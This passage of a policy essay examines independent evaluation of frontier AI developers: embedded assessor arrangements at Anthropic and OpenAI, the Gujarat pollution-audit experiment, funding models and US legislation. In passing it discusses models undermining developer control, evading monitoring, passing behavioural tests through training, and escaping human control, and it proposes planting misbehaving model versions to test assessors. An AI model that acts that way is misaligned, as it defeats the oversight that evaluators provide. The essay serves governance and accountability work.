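3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only to protect certain interests, such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time.
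4. The company can't retaliate over an unflattering finding, and evaluators have funding that would survive one.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

More than 100 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from a larger market for their work. But the first condition also restricts evaluators, because it excludes any organisation that has other significant business with the developer.

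### Anthropic's first partner was also a customer

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced an arrangement that doesn't seem to meet the letter's first condition. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work, an average of at least $200 million a year each. By comparison, METR (2025) said that each of its main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

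Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies would form a joint business group built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude.

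Accenture therefore has a customer's interest in the system, so it doesn't clearly count as a third party under ISO/IEC 17000. Relying on Claude gives Accenture a good reason to look for faults, but selling Claude-based services to its own clients gives it a reason not to publicise them. Anthropic could still benefit from Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI by treating Accenture's tests as a customer's tests and asking someone else to do the independent assessment.

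### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the main terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues.

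Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about how it designs its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms come close to the Forum's conditions, but even a narrow category can cover a lot of evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic's AI-assisted research, for example, was heavily redacted. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

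### METR's October review

Five days after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published a review it had agreed to do under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

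The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, which contained examples missing from the public version. They ran no tests of their own for the review and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or stop its publication.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or its training. Their agreement therefore offers less reassurance as models become more capable.

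They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments, but say none of their conclusions changed. Jurkovic and colleagues were willing to criticise a company on a subject it cares about, even though it could have blocked them. This is better evidence of their impartiality than a favourable review would have been.

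The review is weaker evidence of independence because Anthropic's veto could have influenced it without ever being used. If a developer commissioned ten reviews, four found serious faults, and the developer blocked two of those four, readers would see eight reviews, 25% of them critical, when the true share was 40%. An evaluator who expects a veto might also soften a sentence before sending the draft. There is no sign that either happened here, but readers would have had trouble finding out. The October terms removed the veto.

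### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

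Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. The table compares both groups' terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
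|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Meant to be ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
| Main limits on publication | Redactions in agreed categories | Redactions, and OpenAI's confirmation of what employees say | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

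Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body on the OpenAI Foundation's board, will get the full findings. But the public won't learn what Transluce finds in models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the danger of such models was a main reason for embedding evaluators.

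The rule on employees' statements could also greatly affect what an evaluator can publish. Suppose the engineer who showed legislators 20 logs worked at OpenAI, and a colleague told Apollo Research that the logs came from a batch of 60. Apollo Research could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo Research found separate proof, such as the other 40 logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over its employees' evidence.

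Goodfire will instead analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so Goodfire has ties to two competing developers. Its research could still be excellent, but it would be more useful to OpenAI's staff than to outsiders.

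### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors, but argues it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He accepts it plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, which OpenAI cited in its announcement. Transluce agrees about the access, which it calls "not comparable" to an employee's.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved group contacts assessors at Apollo Research, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably deter an employee who wants to report a problem quietly.

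OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who works at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

A short trial is a sensible way to find problems with security and confidentiality, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Security is a real concern, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. But Altman promised employee-like access, and an employee doesn't need the company's approval for each colleague they talk to. OpenAI could have called the programme a first step towards that promise.

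Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a board or similar body that hears about serious concerns. Six weeks may be enough to judge a fixed set of tests, but a company could easily change its monitoring afterwards.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges objected to METR's role before Anthropic had published the terms. Part of the objection was that METR's staff have friendships with employees of AI companies. Gyges also pointed out that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The six METR researchers at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff, and METR has agreed to work at OpenAI as well.

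METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, which Gyges argues are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also describes an indirect tie to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic. The foundation also funded the organisation from which METR grew. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the foundation expected METR to get this money, but admits having no proof.

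The tokens matter to METR more as a tool it needs for its work than as income. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR would have to raise more money or run fewer tests. The funding tie is harder to assess. A donor who holds shares in Anthropic might prefer good news about the company, but METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it hasn't felt obliged to report favorably.

Gyges' strongest argument is that METR has no authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic can end the arrangement, and METR can't order Anthropic to delay a model or answer a question. METR has said in the past that it didn't claim to be an auditor or to provide meaningful oversight.

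The October terms partly address this by letting METR publish criticism without Anthropic's permission. Expelling METR after a harsh report would also look bad, so publicity gives METR some power. That power will be small if the public stops paying attention, or if the most damaging evidence is of a kind that Anthropic can redact. A law could require developers to use some outside evaluator. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules. But this wouldn't make it harder to dismiss METR or any other particular evaluator.

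### Access without sound evidence

Even an evaluator with full access and no ties to the developer could be wrong. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure this access produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

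In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" claims before anyone knows how to do it. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of its behaviour because training taught it to pass such tests. Evaluators have nothing to check a model's intentions against in the way that an accountant can check a company's cash against its bank statements.

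Supporters of embedding can reply that outsiders are unlikely to develop better methods without seeing how models behave inside the companies. METR's three weeks at Anthropic support this, because its employee found specific weaknesses that the company could then fix. But it is harder to show that a system has no faults, and in its later work at Anthropic, METR still found much of the evidence ambiguous despite far more access.

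Developers could test how reliable a clean report is by planting faults. For example, a company could secretly train ten versions of a model to misbehave in different ways, mix them with ten normal versions, and ask the assessors to tell them apart. If the assessors caught nine faulty versions and wrongly flagged one normal version, their approval of a real model would be strong evidence that it had no similar faults. If they caught only two, their approval would be very weak evidence, even if they had read many internal documents.

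## Who should choose, pay and check the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors, and either company can end its arrangement. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in western India, where researchers stopped companies from choosing their own auditors and measured what changed.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. Under the original rules, most of these plants chose and paid their own private auditors. As safeguards, the state regulator recertified auditors every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit at a textile mill, the most common kind of plant, would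 have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

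1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

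At the other plants, the researchers ran similar repeat checks near the end to see how honestly auditors reported under the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of those plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% just below it (between 75% and 100% of the limit). The repeat checks found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were just below it. Across all the pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat checks found it.

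The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where repeat checks found 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

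Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a drop of 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where they were likely to lead to punishment.

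### What the experiment can't separate

All the changes applied to every plant under the new rules, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat checks would achieve alone. The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, but jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started in January, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers didn't randomise who got the bonus, and something else could have changed at the same time.

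Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees, checks and random assignment depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing more if nobody checked their work. With checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seem lenient because plants would hire them. Random assignment alone wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings.

The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. The regulator approved a version of it in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed price. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually start colluding with auditors.

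The Gujarat results may not carry over to AI, for two reasons. First, the researchers could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year, far more than the number of organisations that can test a frontier model. Second, many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have known that their figures were false, whereas a biased AI evaluator may be sincere. Paying for accuracy worked in Gujarat but failed to remove the sincere bias of the advisers in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment. For AI, who chooses the evaluator may therefore matter more than whether accurate evaluators get a bonus.

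### Three other warnings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate securities built from risky mortgages. A bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency could try another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. The agencies sometimes had the skill to see the danger. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a single agency, in which the team that monitored existing ratings judged such securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

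In 2008, New York State's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required banks to pay for ratings upfront. Banks could no longer withhold the fee after a bad rating, but they could still take their next security to another agency.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a certificate from a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, when it filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland checked the company's quality system and documents, and announced its visits in advance, which gave staff time to hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices themselves, though they had to act on signs of a problem. EU medical device law now requires surprise audits at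 least once every five years. AI evaluators could take a similar precaution by using an ordinary account, which the developer can't recognise, to test the model that customers receive.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that, of 391 employers checked, only 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted the required notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because employers largely decide whether their own tools are covered, and outsiders can't see which tools they use. Enforcement was weak. The state comptroller reported in 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found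 at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

### Four ways to pay

The table compares four ways to fund AI evaluation. It shows the usual form of each, which a law or contract could change.

| | Developer pays directly | Compulsory pooled fund | Public funding | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The developer | The fund's administrator | A government agency | The insurer |
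| Who pays? | The developer | All developers, through fees | Taxpayers | The developer, through premiums |
| Who can dismiss the evaluator? | The developer | The administrator, or the body that approves evaluators | The government | The insurer |
| Who rechecks the work? | Often nobody | Other approved evaluators | Another public body, if the law provides one | The insurer, after claims |
| Who bears liability if the evaluator misses a danger? | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer, though the evaluator can lose its approval | Mainly the developer | The insurer, up to the policy's limit |

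Having the developer pay the evaluator is the quickest option to arrange and needs no new law. But it also lets a developer pay one of its own large customers to evaluate it, as Anthropic is doing with Accenture. A contract can guarantee the fee whatever the result, but it can't easily stop the evaluator from hoping to be hired again.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and collect the developers' fees. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that Congress should have the government oversee private auditors because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Developers would opt in to the fees, which makes the clearinghouse easier to start but would let a developer that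 expects a bad report stay out.

Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would select and pay them. To bid, an evaluator would submit a plan specifying the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. The administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. It would pay for each completed stage whatever the findings, with no bonus for finding more faults. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement.

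An arbitrator would settle disputes about access. If evidence were still missing, the evaluator could report that it didn't have enough to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding its logs.

Unlike Gujarat's system, this one has a committee choose among bids, which would give evaluators a reason to please the committee. The administrator could instead hold a lottery among the evaluators whose plans met the standard. A harsh report would then not affect an evaluator's chance of getting more work.

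Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that an independent non-profit run the fund, partly because competitors that pool their money may face antitrust concerns. It also proposes that industry help write the rules for who counts as an independent assessor. Developers know what good security requires, but they could argue for rules that exclude their critics. A fund that relies on voluntary contributions can also run out of money. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

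With public funding, evaluators don't need developers' money, though governments have their own stakes in AI. A public agency can also charge fees to the companies whose products it reviews. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, while the agency decides whether to approve them.

An insurer that chooses the evaluator has a reason to want an accurate answer, because it has to pay the claims if it underestimates a risk. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists insurance cover among the possible rewards for developers that accept verification. But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to cover. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million,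 but the insurer's expected payout is only $1 million, so it has little reason to pay for a thorough test. Insurance works better for common, moderate losses, such as those caused by a customer service system's errors.

A compulsory pooled fund with a lottery seems the best of the four options for frontier models. Developers could still hire their own evaluators, as long as readers could tell the two kinds of report apart.

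### Rechecking the work

Kalkar and colleagues want the body that approves evaluators to review some of their evaluations, as the US accounting oversight board does with audits of public companies. It would review a random sample, evaluations with especially serious consequences, and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Part of the pooled fund would pay for other evaluators to repeat tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto the repeat tests.

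Checking even a modest share of evaluations would reach most evaluators. If each evaluation had an independent 20% chance of being repeated as a check, as in Gujarat, an evaluator that did ten a year would have an 89% chance of being checked at least once that year (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If a repeat cost as much as the original, the checks would add about a fifth to total spending on evaluations.

Repeating a test of an AI model is harder than measuring a chimney's emissions again, because the developer would have to keep the exact version of the model available, and results can differ by chance even when both tests are done honestly.

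The people who did the repeat checks in Gujarat weren't allowed to audit the kind of plant they were checking, so they weren't competing with the auditors for work. In AI, METR might have to check Apollo Research one year and be checked by it the next, which would give each a reason to go easy on the other. University laboratories or a national measurement institute could do the repeat checks instead, if they agreed not to take evaluation contracts.

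Nobody has tested these arrangements on AI. To start, a fund could assign evaluators by lottery for a random half of its evaluations, let developers choose them for the other half, and then repeat a sample from each. With perhaps 40 evaluations, compared with 473 plants in the Gujarat trial, it could detect only a large difference, but the Gujarat trial did find a large one.

### What US laws and proposals would do

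American legislators often call outside evaluators "independent verification organizations". Their measures differ most in whether anyone has to use these organisations and in who decides which ones qualify.

| Measure | Status | Must developers be evaluated? | Who approves evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No | A state agency, under rules due by January 2028 |
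| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | The law covers auditors, not developers | Auditors register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, it creates a voluntary pilot | The state, which can choose up to five |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 | The law names no authority |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, the largest frontier developers every six months | The Department of Commerce |
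| White House accord | Released September 2026 | Companies promise it voluntarily | Nobody |

California's SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets a company pay its evaluator at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The evaluator must be free of the company's control and must report changes in its funding every year. The state can suspend or remove it over conflicts of interest. Under these rules, the company can still choose and rehire its evaluator, which is the arrangement that Gujarat replaced. According to CIO Dive, California's other new law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

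SB 813 also limits what a developer can gain from a good report. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant but doesn't settle the case. An earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Dropping that presumption was sensible while developers choose their own evaluators, because it would have made a lenient evaluator much more valuable to them.

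In Connecticut, companies that pass verification can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that promotes this model, says they also earn a "trusted market signal". A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would instead protect the evaluators, who could be sued only for wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since a developer could otherwise threaten a small non-profit with a ruinous lawsuit over an honest finding. But the draft would also protect careless evaluators. A narrower rule could block developers' lawsuits over honest findings and still let people harmed by a negligent evaluation sue.

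Illinois has enacted the strongest audit requirement so far. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law doesn't say who checks this. It is also unclear how independent an auditor can be if the developer hires it. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, criticizes the law for relying on a profession that doesn't exist yet.

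The federal FRONTIER AI Act would require more frequent checks and license the evaluators. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step but says it lacks truly independent verification and doesn't require records made at the time of the work. Such records are important because an evaluator who arrives six months later can't examine failed runs that nobody recorded.

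The White House accord depends on companies to police themselves. According to Desai, an independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the assessors' findings and the company's response. That could help a serious warning reach the board, but the accord doesn't stop a company from choosing an assessor that is unlikely to give one.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues say the bill defines such a risk as a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Without licences, new evaluators could start quickly, and a hostile government could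 not exclude its critics by refusing to license them. But the government also could not revoke the licence of an evaluator whose work was poor. A developer could keep hiring that evaluator, and the high threshold for government action would make the evaluator's mistakes harder to correct.

None of the provisions that Kalkar and colleagues list would assign evaluators to developers. Legislators have paid more attention to who may evaluate AI than to who chooses the evaluators.

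### Would it cost too much?

For the largest developers, the fees would be small. If the fund paid for 20 evaluations of frontier models a year at $5 million each, the total would be $100 million. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion, so the fees would have been about a third of 1% of that. A start-up with $20 million in revenue couldn't afford a $5 million evaluation, but at the same rate it would pay about $66,000. Desai similarly argues that small companies will go without assurance if it costs too much. Kalkar and colleagues propose charging fees on a sliding scale and limiting independent verification to uses with serious enough risks.

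Delay could cost developers more than the fees. If only one team can test for biological risks, several companies may have to wait for it. The administrator could book evaluators before a model is finished and set a time limit for each test, but too short a limit would lead to weak reports.

### Are there enough evaluators?

Choosing evaluators by lottery achieves little if only two organisations can do the work. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the few qualified people already work for developers or for the evaluators that developers hire. They suggest setting aside part of the fund to train people and support new organisations, and letting specialists work together under one evaluator that takes responsibility for the work.

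Longer assignments would also make better use of the experts. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors may need more than a year with a client if its business takes a long time to understand. But an evaluator who stays for years may grow close to the staff. A fixed term of perhaps two years would limit this, if the developer couldn't end it early and the evaluator couldn't return for several years afterwards. The evaluator would have time to learn the systems and much less reason to worry about being invited back.

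### Could politicians or companies capture the system?

Taking the choice of evaluator away from developers gives somebody else power over them. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, for example, the Department of Commerce would license the evaluators. A government could refuse a licence to an evaluator that criticised a favoured company, or assign the harshest evaluator to a company it disliked.

Giving industry more influence creates the opposite danger. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. It would resemble FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a regulator could find experts more easily than a government agency, but the companies it vets might have a say in how strict it is.

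Some precautions work against both dangers. Legislators can fix the fees in law, so that the fund's directors don't have to ask for money every year. They can also give the directors fixed terms and require the fund to publish its reasons whenever it rejects an evaluator. A lottery helps too, because neither a minister nor a company can influence a fair draw. Someone still has to decide which evaluators enter it, so those who are excluded should be able to appeal.

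### Catastrophes and everyday harm

Kalkar and colleagues mainly object that most of these measures focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. A hiring system that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants would fall far below the threshold in Anthropic's draft. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine AI where people use it. The same model might need no outside evaluation when it drafts emails but a thorough one when it screens job applicants. Two of the paper's four writers organise a forum that develops this kind of testing, so they may gain from a broader system.

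The narrower focus is reasonable because there are few evaluators and a catastrophe may be impossible to reverse, whereas a court can order an employer to compensate rejected applicants. People disagree about which harms matter most, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that there is little agreement even on the key risks or how they might arise. Legislators are better placed than evaluators to decide which harms to prioritise, because evaluators might favour the risks they already know how to test.

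Testing AI models and testing how companies use them require different experts, so the two need not compete for people. Testing whether a model can help someone make a virus requires biologists and specialists in elicitation, while testing a hiring system requires statisticians and people who know employment law. A fund could keep a separate budget and list of evaluators for each kind of test. Developers would pay for tests of their models, and companies that use AI in risky ways would pay for tests of those uses.
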